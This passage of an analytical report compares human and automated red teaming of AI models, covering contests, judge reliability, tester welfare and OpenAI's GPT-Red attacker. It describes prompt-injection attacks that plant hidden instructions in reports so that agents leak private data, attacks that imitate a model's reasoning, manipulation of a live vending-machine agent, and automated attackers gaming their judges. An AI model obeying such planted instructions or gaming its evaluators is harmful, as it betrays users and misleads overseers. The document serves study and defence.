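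Contestants' success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but against Claude Opus in only 13.

Gray Swan has since made this a recurring event. Reflection AI, a sponsor, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 contest, its largest yet according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Public contestants attack models in simulated environments, with the models' safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards,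 for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the External Red Team Alliance, which the company launched in July 2026 alongside its own product-testing team. One part of the alliance funds 18 university groups on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026). The other part is a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's tests where its own staff lack a language, a regional background or a technical skill. Microsoft argues that no single company can hold all this knowledge, which is plausible, but the announcement sets out a plan and has no findings to support it yet.

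The published numbers show how differently these groups work:

| Testers | Who chose what to look for | Attempts | Success rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324 crowdworkers | Mostly the testers | 38,961 conversations | about 35%, self-scored | mostly $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations |
| 20 Korean students and graduates | The researchers | 82 conversations | 63%, self-scored | $38 per session |
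| Almost 2,000 contestants, spring 2025 | The organisers | about 1.8 million | about 3% | $171,800 in prizes |
| 464 contestants, late 2025 | The organisers | 271,588 | 3.2% | $40,000 in prizes |

The students' success rates can't be compared directly with the contestants', because the students scored their own attacks, held long conversations and faced different models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 12.7% for the spring contest, higher than the 3% in the table because it divides successes by user sessions rather than attempts.

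The second column matters more for combined testing. Crowdworkers with open instructions and experts on an exploratory campaign can report issues that nobody asked about. Contests award prizes only for the listed actions, so they are good at finding attacks on known issues but poorly suited to finding new issues.

### Cost and speed

Human testing is slow. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers could complete at least ten conversations an hour, so the whole dataset took up to about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Kim and colleagues' participants each managed about four conversations in 45 minutes, and 14 of the 20 said the session was too short.

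Direct payments to testers are small. At crowdworker rates, each successful attack cost about $4 to $5. Prize money came to about $2.80 per success in the spring 2025 contest and $4.60 in the later one, while the Korean study paid about $15. But these figures exclude the cost of staff who designed the tests, ran the sites and judged the results, and repeats of the same fault count as separate successes. Finding a distinct failure could cost many times more. Ahmad and colleagues give no figure for expert testing, but they say it may be too expensive for smaller organisations to do at scale.

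### Uneven skill and narrow habits

About 50 of Ganguli and colleagues' 324 crowdworkers produced around 80% of the attacks, and some were clearly better than others at drawing harmful replies. The main comparisons between models held up after the researchers corrected for the uneven output and the differences in skill. However, statistical correction cannot add the ideas that a wider group would have had, so coverage still depends on who takes part. Of the 115 crowdworkers who filled in a survey about themselves, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25.

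Successful testers also repeat themselves. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, one person made 63 successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models, with small variations on a single template. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Some of the steepest rises came when contestants found a template that worked widely and reused it, so the growth in successes may not mean that the supply of new faults is endless.

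Help from the researchers can also narrow the range of attacks that testers try. Kim and colleagues gave their participants a card with six suggested approaches, and one of them, role play, appeared in 37 of the 82 conversations. One participant used role play in five of their eight attacks, with a different character each time. Participants said the card helped them get started, so there is a trade-off between helping beginners succeed and getting them to try different approaches.

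A count of successes can also undervalue the best testers. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks they took from a much weaker model, Qwen3 VL, worked on Claude Opus. A contestant who spends a week on the hardest target may succeed only once, but that success can reveal a weakness that most other models share.

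### Findings that don't repeat

Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models. The results held up fairly well for the Claude and GPT models, but even for these, they describe the success rate on the second run only as 50% or more. The contest had judged each attack once, so some of the wins were partly luck.

Software can rerun a person's prompt a hundred times at little cost, so it is fairly easy to check how often the prompt produces a bad reply. A contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2024 required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad replies, according to Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2024).

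Repeating the search itself is much harder. A tester who found a fault by following a hunch may not be able to explain the hunch, and another tester given the same brief will try other things. When a developer updates the model and brings in a new group of testers, fewer findings could mean a safer model or a less inventive group. Ahmad and colleagues warn that expert findings go out of date as products change, which is one reason OpenAI turns some of them into automated tests.

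### What the work does to testers

Red teamers have to read disturbing material and help produce it, often by playing someone malicious. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this makes the work different from content moderation, and that employers should treat the risk as a matter of workplace safety. Much of their case rests on analogies to soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, who suffer lasting effects from taking part in violence, and to an experiment in which people showed real stress when told to give electric shocks to a virtual character.

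*AURA* (2024) found poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (distress at acting against one's own values) among people who work with harmful AI content. Some of the moral injury came from red teaming itself. One red teamer was reassured by having a prepared list of prompts, because someone else had thought them up.

Kim and colleagues surveyed participants just before and just after the task. Distress and negative feelings both rose, with effect sizes of about 1, which is conventionally considered large. Participants also became less confident that other people valued their group, although their own self-esteem didn't change detectably. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The study is small and has no control group, but it may understate the risk because the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs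 of trauma. However, nobody reported lasting distress, and many participants valued the chance to protect others like them.

By contrast, the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study said they enjoyed the task and reported few negative emotions. This may be because they could choose topics they were comfortable with, while the Korean participants had to provoke insults aimed at themselves. If so, protecting testers may conflict with finding harms, because the people best placed to recognise a harm may also be the ones it hurts most.

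It is hard to establish how common such effects are across the industry. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) note in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that non-disclosure agreements often hide how companies do this work and who does it.

### More capable models need more expert testers

Some crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study asked the model how to make weapons or drugs. The researchers couldn't be sure these workers knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because testers need more knowledge to judge more capable models and more effort to break better defended ones.

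Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, sees the second effect already. When the Arena opened in September 2024, the contestants were attacking chatbots, and the most successful was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking them. Attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000, but only because the company has worked to keep its members interested. Fredrikson still thinks that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice. (Gray Swan needs recruits, so it has a reason to be encouraging.)

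Judging an AI system's output is probably harder to teach than attacking the system. A law graduate can learn to manipulate an agent, and in a contest, software can confirm that the agent made a forbidden payment. But a short course would not teach the same person to judge whether a plan for a biology experiment would work.

### Can a program decide what to look for?

CSET accepts that software can take over the tedious parts of testing, such as running each prompt many times. But it argues that automation frameworks like the UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect and Microsoft's PyRIT can't answer one of the most important questions, which is what kinds of flaw to test for.

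CSET's argument is true almost by definition for tools like these, because they run tests that somebody else has specified. It is weaker for systems that propose their own goals, such as the model that listed goals for Beutel and colleagues' attacker, or that find new classes of attack, as OpenAI's program did with Atlas. The argument therefore fails for examples and attacks, but neither system disproves it for new issues.

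A proper test would give a program a product without a list of risks and ask it to propose kinds of fault. The developers would then mark which proposals were both new to them and worth fixing. Human testers should take the same test, since they can also miss whole issues, such as the lack of requests for harmful code in Ganguli and colleagues' data.

The DEF CON contest suggests one way to automate more of the decision about whether a behaviour is a flaw. As there is no standard definition of a flaw, the organisers counted any behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. A program could read the model card and write a test for each behaviour it describes. If GPT-4o's model card had specified a single preset voice, a program that could process audio might have caught the voice imitation even if nobody had thought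 to test for it. However, the contest's judges still worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand. If a model card doesn't mention a behaviour, a person also has to decide whether it is a flaw.

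## Who decides whether a behaviour is unsafe?

Testers can judge a target's behaviour in three ways. They can run a fixed check, such as searching an agent's outgoing email for a secret. They can have a model read the reply and apply written rules, or they can ask a person.

### Which judge suits which fault

A fixed check works best when software can observe the failure, as with prompt injections and leaks of a known secret. Google's check for the leaked passport number is one example. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) automates attacks on AI agents and judges each attempt from the record of what the agent did and the state of its environment afterwards.

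Keyword checks do badly when the failure depends on meaning. In the television test, a program that searched for "Monica" would wrongly flag any reply that named her only as Ross's sister, and miss one saying that Chandler ends up with Ross's sister. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword check with GPT-4 on 100 replies that three experts had labelled. Each missed 13% of the harmful replies, but the keyword check wrongly flagged 53% of the safe ones and GPT-4 only 5%.

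Model judges are either classifiers trained specifically to detect unsafe behaviour or general chat models instructed to do so. They are cheap enough to run on every reply. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

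People are most useful when the answer depends on local or specialist knowledge. For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 6,448 prompts from six Asian countries, each pairing a short question with a picture. A model's advice to pack an e-cigarette is harmless for travellers in most countries, but following it in Singapore is illegal. Giving someone a clock is physically safe but taboo in Chinese culture, because the phrase for it sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Three local raters therefore judged safety and cultural appropriateness separately. However, RAND, a US research institute, describes expert grading as too slow and expensive for large-scale evaluation.

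### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a program sends 10,000 probes and the target fails on 50 of them (0.5%). The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe replies. It will flag 45 of the 50 failures, but also about 498 of the 9,950 safe replies. Only 8% of the 543 flags are real failures. Anyone who counted every flag as a failure would report an attack success rate of 5.4%, eleven times the true rate.

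This isn't an unusually bad judge. GPT-4's error rates in the keyword comparison were similar, yet 33 of its 36 flags were correct, because 38 of the 100 replies in that sample were harmful. The same judge looks much worse when failures are rare:

| True failure rate | Failures flagged | Safe replies flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
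| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

Someone has to read the flagged replies to find the real failures. For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) hired professional raters to check harmful images, and the raters took just over five minutes per example. They answered several questions about each, so a simple verdict might be quicker. At five minutes each, checking 543 flagged replies would take 45 hours, or about an hour for every real failure. Finding the five failures that the judge missed would mean spending nearly 800 hours reading the other 9,457 replies.

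Cutting false alarms would reduce this work more than catching more failures would. Halving the judge's false alarms would save about 20 hours of reading, while catching all 50 failures would add only five real flags.

A real bulk run shows both kinds of error. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, sent a small open model 4 million probes, made up of 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests. Two automated judges scored the replies, and a blind human audit covered 500 of them. Weighted to represent the whole run, the audit gives these figures:

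| Judge | Replies flagged | Flags that were harmful | Share caught of the harmful replies that either judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient about what to flag | about 174,000 | 14% | 85% |
| Strict about what to flag | about 11,000 | 79% | 30% |
| Both had to agree | about 5,000 | 88% | 15% |

Requiring both judges to agree removed most of the false alarms, but also most of the harmful replies. The audit also found that 3 of 96 replies that both judges had passed were harmful. At that rate, the judges would have missed over 100,000 harmful replies among 3.8 million, several times the roughly 29,000 they flagged between them. This estimate is very rough because it rests on three replies, but even the bottom of its confidence interval, about 1%, would mean that the judges missed more harmful replies than they caught.

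### How well model judges match people

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether model judges are too strict or too lenient. *SARSteer* (2025) and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found mostly false alarms. In SARSteer's sample, all 43 false alarms were replies in which the model refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found the opposite, with a judge that rarely raised false alarms but missed subtle harms. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on the same replies and found both patterns:

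| Judge tested | Replies checked | Flags that people confirmed | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 81% | 2% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 | 69% | 5% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 94% | about 13% |
| Gao, trained classifier | 596 | 84% | 3% |
| Gao, three chat models | 596 | 81% to 94% | 35% to 94% |

Gao's chat models were small and used an untuned prompt, so their results are stronger evidence against using judges like these than against using the best ones.

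Overall agreement can hide these errors. The judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* agreed with the human annotator on 95% of replies, yet only 79 of its 114 flags were correct. About 90% of the replies were safe, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotator about 90% of the time.

The worst results for automated judges come from replies to actual attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 attack replies that one automated judge had flagged. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, though the paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other automated judges were right little more than half the time. This test is harder than usual because the first judge had already filtered out the obvious refusals, but flagged replies are the ones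 a developer would have to sort through.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. When three of the four judges misjudged a reply, the fourth's accuracy fell to as low as 17%, so the judges were making many of the same mistakes. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), by contrast, the three judges, two of them small models, were unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 replies.

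### People disagree too

A judge's apparent errors are sometimes disagreements about the right answer. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two models rated 80 examples of model reasoning on a five-point scale. Two people gave the same score 81% of the time, while a model and a person did so 85% of the time. A model judge could hardly be expected to match people more closely, although 80 examples is a small sample.

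Even experts can disagree about whether a reply is safe. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 replies about mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, because each had a consistent but different view of how much risk to accept and how directive a model should be. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports more encouraging results for automation. A model judge's safety ratings aligned with those of experienced clinicians, and the model was usually stricter when they differed. But that result may depend on which clinicians set the standard.

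Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest held in 2023, is an early example of filters and people disagreeing. Contestants looked for harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures, and submitted about 1,500 images. Five professional raters checked each one. Automated filters passed as safe 14% of the images that the raters found harmful, or 9.9% of all submissions. The filters are now old, and contestants were looking for difficult cases, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

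The contestants also disagreed with the raters. Contestants labelled 821 images as sexually explicit, and a majority of raters gave that label to 769. For stereotypes and bias, the numbers were 407 and 3. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds affect what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their raters were probably less diverse than the contestants. If the raters' decision is final, almost none of the contestants' findings about stereotypes are counted.

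Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, showed 1,000 images from the contest to 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. If background made no difference, the probability that a person from one group gave a higher harm score than a person from another would be 0.5. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters. It was 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest, a negligible difference. Overall reliability was only 0.24, but the researchers had deliberately picked images that divided the original raters.

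Individual cases can divide groups much more sharply. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a chatbot that responded cheerfully when a user proposed looking for a "lynching tree". Among the US raters who judged the conversation, 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters called it unsafe. These percentages are rough because the groups are small, but a panel of five could easily reach either verdict depending on who was on it.

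*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) identifies three causes of disagreement: raters apply the task wrongly, the policy is ambiguous, or people have different values. Better training can address the mistakes, and clearer rules can address the ambiguity. When values differ, a majority vote reduces the disagreement to a single label, so reporting how the raters split is more informative. *PluriHarms* (2026) makes this possible by collecting 100 ratings for each prompt, along with information about the raters.

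### Generators that exploit the judge

Beutel and colleagues warn that an automated attacker rewarded by a judge can succeed by finding the judge's weaknesses instead of the target's. The judge's errors can also produce false successes when the attacker does no learning. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, 50 attempts at one request have a 92% chance of producing at least one false success.

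The errors are concentrated on certain requests. For the 20 requests that Biroli's target resisted best, people confirmed only 2 of the 97 flags that the lenient judge alone had raised, so almost all the apparent successes on these requests were the judge's mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that such errors can change which attack looks best. On one model, an attack that tries many random variations had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's false alarms.

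Training can make the problem worse. Suppose one tactic produces a harmful reply 10% of the time, while another never does but causes a false alarm 30% of the time. The second tactic brings the attacker three times the reward, so training will favour it. Schwinn and colleagues followed several attacks as the probes were refined, and found no clear rise in how harmful people considered the replies.

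The risk is greater when the judge is weak. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains an attacker without relying on a strong judge. Either a small model or the target itself scores each attempt, using criteria written by another model. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses one model to reward its attacker and a different one for the final scoring, with people checking the results. This prevents the attacker from training directly against the final judge, but the two judges may still make some of the same mistakes.

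Another approach is to score the request and the reply separately. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that sells this kind of testing, does this. Graders score the request before they see the reply, because the same request can look more malicious next to a dangerous reply than next to a harmless one. They then score the reply by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. The two scores determine how serious the finding is. For example, if the model writes a working security scanner, the finding is of medium severity when the user asked to check their own code, and critical when the user named someone else as the target.

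Separate scores should make some of the judge's errors harder to exploit. An attacker gains little by making its requests sound more alarming if the target still refuses, because a refusal gives the user nothing. For the same reason, the 43 refusals that SARSteer's judge wrongly flagged would no longer count as unsafe. An attacker could still exploit mistakes in how the judge scores replies, so people would need to check a sample of those scores.

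### Judging human and automated testers fairly

A comparison between people, programs and combined testing should use one judge throughout. Otherwise, a difference in the results may come from the judges. But using the same judge isn't enough if it makes different errors on different testers' results. On average,

measured rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (share of safe replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

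Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of failures and wrongly flagged 16% of safe replies on the first target, but caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 30% of safe replies on the second.

The same thing could happen when comparing testers. If a program's unusual probes produce odd replies that the judge often mistakes for failures, the program will appear to find more failures than it does. Researchers therefore need to have people label a sample of the replies each group of testers gets, and then report the judge's errors separately for each group.

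They can then correct the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to

true rate = (measured rate − share of safe replies wrongly flagged) / (share of failures caught − share of safe replies wrongly flagged).

In the example of 10,000 probes, this gives (5.425% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 0.5%, the correct answer. But when failures are rare, a small error in estimating how often the judge flags safe replies can make the result badly wrong. If researchers believed that the judge wrongly flagged 5.4% of safe replies instead of 5%, they would calculate a true rate of only 0.03%. Measuring the judge's false-flag rate to within 0.4 percentage points would require about 11,000 labelled safe replies, more than the whole test run contains. Gao suggests a simpler correction: multiply the success rate by the share of flags that people confirm. That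 share depends on how common failures are, so researchers have to measure it on the test run itself, not on a balanced sample. Neither correction identifies which flags are real, so people still have to read the flagged replies to count distinct failures.

The judge also shouldn't know who wrote the probe. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used blind labelling in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Two of them labelled the same 1,200 replies without knowing which model had written each reply, what the automated judge had decided or what the other person had chosen. Their agreement was 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their disagreements by discussion before comparing their labels with the automated judge's.

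Judges may still recognise a program's probes when the writer's name is hidden. Schwinn and colleagues showed their labellers the original harmful request and the reply, without the attack's changes to the request. A comparison of human and automated testers could similarly replace each probe with a plain statement of its goal, as long as the judge could still understand the reply. In combined testing, someone other than the tester should make the final decision, since testers who have seen a program's verdict may accept it.

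## On the same targets, do people or programs find more?

The published comparisons of people and programs have conflicting results. In 2024, expert testers did far better than six automated attacks. In October 2025, a crowd of contestants did better than an automated search. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its attacker model, GPT-Red, had beaten people by a wide margin. In all three cases, researchers set the goals in advance and measured how often each side achieved them. The results therefore concern attacks on known issues and don't show whether people or programs would discover more new ones.

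### Experts against ready-made attacks, 2024

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four defences against jailbreaks, each applied to the same small open model, Llama 3 8B. Human testers tried to get the model to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Most of them had already tested at least three leading models before release. They used an ordinary chat window and had up to 30 minutes for each request. If the first tester got only part of what the request asked for, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a supposed success, a third tried.

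The automated side used six published attacks with their default settings. Two could read the model's weights, which the people couldn't. But each attack had to work in a single message, while the people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the people's successes took more than one turn. For both sides, a success counted only if both GPT-4o and a human reviewer accepted it.

Li and colleagues also pooled the six attacks, counting a request as broken if any of them worked. On the three defences they tested with both people and automated attacks, people broke 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more of the requests than the pooled attacks did. The paper writes these differences with a percent sign, which makes them look like relative increases. On the fourth defence, a commercial one, people broke 70.4% of the requests. Its developers had reported 0% for every automated attack, but with a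 different set-up, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two figures directly.

These large differences were a good reason to distrust defences that developers had tested only with single messages. They are weaker evidence that people are better attackers than programs, because the study included no automated attack that works over several turns. One existed, but its developers hadn't released the code when Li and colleagues ran their tests. The effort was also hard to compare. One 30-minute attempt at every request would take 120 hours of skilled work for each defence, while nobody tuned the automated attacks.

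A second experiment used a model that researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so Li and colleagues removed it and ended testing after 240 hours in total. On 43 questions, people's success rate was 39.6 percentage points above that of the best single automated attack, but only 25.6 points above that of all six pooled. The gap shrank because different programs succeeded on different questions, so comparing people with only one program can make automation look weaker than it is.

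### A crowd against one search, 2025

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave people and a program the same kind of task. More than 500 people took part in their contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote hidden instructions for an AI agent to read, as in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran later. The agents ran on models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, and some of them had added defences.

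The program was related to Rainbow Teaming and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite attacks. It could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instructions, and people settled contestants' appeals.

The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common:

| Tester | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
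| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run | 69% |
| The two other contestants who tried all 29 | below 69% |

People usually quote the first row, but it counts a scenario as broken by people if even one contestant broke it. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the search ran once. If each contestant had only a 5% chance of breaking a given scenario, independently of the others, at least one of a hundred contestants would break it 99.4% of the time. Many of the contestants' attempts failed, and on one task only about 1 in 500 attempts against GPT-5 Mini worked.

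Pooling several runs might help the search in the same way. If each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three runs would together break 97% of the scenarios, but fewer if the runs tended to fail on the same ones. Nasr and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect extra runs to help a lot because results varied widely between runs.

The comparison with individuals is fairer but includes only three people. The best of them beat the search by about two scenarios, and the search beat the other two people. All three may have put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest also rewarded short attacks, so some of their attempts, unlike the search's, went into shortening an attack that already worked.

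As a group, people needed fewer queries than the search to reach a given level of success. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies in its attacks. For a developer in late 2025, then, the search was roughly as good as one strong contestant, and a large contest would still find attacks that it missed.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

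GPT-Red is a much larger effort than either of these automated systems. It learns through self-play against a separate group of target models, which learn to resist it. Its training consists mostly of ordinary office, browsing and coding tasks that OpenAI turned into tests (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

Suppose the target's job is to make slides from some market reports. The training program picks one report for GPT-Red to alter and sets an attack goal, such as getting the target to send private data to an outsider. GPT-Red sees the user's request and the original report, writes a version of the report with hidden instructions, and tries it on the target. It can read what the target did, edit the report and try again, or write code that tests many versions at once.

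When GPT-Red finishes refining its attack or runs out of time, it submits a final version. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. The target then continues its task. GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack works, and the target receives one if it resists the attack and finishes the slides.

In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so OpenAI trained the attacker against many targets with different strengths. In a test with nine fixed targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses in the particular model it was attacking. Attackers trained without a changing target were good mainly at breaking the model they had trained against.

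OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing as it spends on the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest safety training run on record. GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that take several turns, and jailbreaks. The paper gives no success rates comparing GPT-Red with people on these tasks, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Red is weaker than people at them.

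### What 84% against 13% means

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had trained on different scenarios and goals. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and people on 13%.

It isn't clear what the 13% measures. The announcement counts scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in terms of average attack success rate. These can be very different. If people write 20 attacks for each of ten scenarios, and two of the 20 work in each scenario, their average success rate is 10% but they have broken all ten scenarios.

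The contest's data suggest that the 13% can't be the share of scenarios that contestants broke between them. Dziemian and colleagues published a breakdown of a collection of successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. It includes 109 attacks that worked on GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so contestants must have broken at least 13. GPT-5.1 took part in at most 37 scenarios, so the contestants' combined success rate against it was at least 35% and could be much higher.

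A more likely explanation is that the 13% is an average over individual attacks. Wallace and colleagues say they took the contest's dataset, removed each human-written attack and had a model write a new one. If they used all 2,679 attacks, about 96% of the human attacks came from successes against other models. GPT-Red, by contrast, could practise on GPT-5.1 itself. This is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published the calculation, and its announcement describes people and GPT-Red as independently attacking GPT-5.1. But it would explain why GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without access to the target, did about as well as people. That result would be surprising if the people had been testing and revising their attacks on GPT-5.1, but much less so if most had been attacking other models.

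The resources are no easier to compare. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many people took part or how long they had. If they were the contestants, 464 people took part over three weeks, but they divided their time among 13 models. Most models attracted 130 to 160 people. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds and appears to have received fewer attempts than any other model. Skill and effort were also concentrated, since the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A simple average over everyone's attacks could therefore be a poor measure of what the best testers can do.

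Contestants could test an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, so both they and GPT-Red could learn from the target's replies. But contestants typed their attacks into a web page, while GPT-Red could run code that tried many versions at once. GPT-Red's testing tool can also return feedback from judge models and the target's word probabilities. Contestants saw the target's replies and, after submitting an attack, the judges' verdict.

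The contest paid $40,000 in prizes, while GPT-Red's training took as much computing as a major stage in building a commercial model. Comparing these totals is unfair to GPT-Red, because OpenAI pays for the training once and can then use the attacker on many products. A fair comparison would need the cost of each additional test, which neither the paper nor the announcement gives. So the condition that both sides have the same resources is not met, or at least nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

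The people and the programs may also not have faced quite the same target, because a model may be easier or harder to attack when it reasons first. Dziemian and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Wallace and colleagues used a high level of reasoning in their later tests of OpenAI's models, in what they call the same setting, but they don't say what level of reasoning they used for the comparison with people.

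GPT-Red's 84% is still impressive. Even if contestants broke twice the minimum number of scenarios, or about 70%, GPT-Red would still have done better than all of them together. But the ratio of 84 to 13 doesn't mean that GPT-Red is six times as good as a person.

### What GPT-Red did beyond the contest

The comparisons between programs are better controlled, because OpenAI could give them the same scenarios and tools. Giving GPT-5.5 access to the target raised its success rate well above that of people. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of trial runs. So feedback from the target and GPT-Red's special training both helped. The difference between the two models was clearest on hard problems. On ten tasks that required extracting private data from a coding agent, they made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

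OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live agent.

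This is better evidence of practical ability than a contest scenario, because GPT-Red didn't know exactly how the real system worked. But it did have a simulation that closely matched the live agent, which few outside attackers would have. No person tried the same three goals, so the test can't show whether GPT-Red was better than an experienced human tester, who may well also be able to change a vending machine's prices.

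GPT-Red's most notable discovery was a class of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red found them, and they worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI calls the class novel, but people had used this kind of attack too. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attempts into 27 strategies, they found it in nearly 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of any strategy, at 4.3%. Wallace and colleagues say that the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, and that another research group found it independently at around the same time.

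The 4.3% and the 95% come from different tasks and targets, so the gap doesn't measure how much better GPT-Red's versions were. The example still suggests that people and the program reached the same category of attack, in OpenAI's terms, and that the program then produced very effective attacks within it. This is a success for automation, but not evidence that the program finds categories that people can't.

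OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the contest on the new model, none of them worked, while new attacks from GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. GPT-Red is therefore a better test of GPT-5.6 than a collection of old human attacks. But the comparison doesn't include new attacks by people, who could adapt to GPT-5.6 just as GPT-Red does. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red didn't consider, and that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than people.

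### Why the result reversed

The three comparisons differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome:

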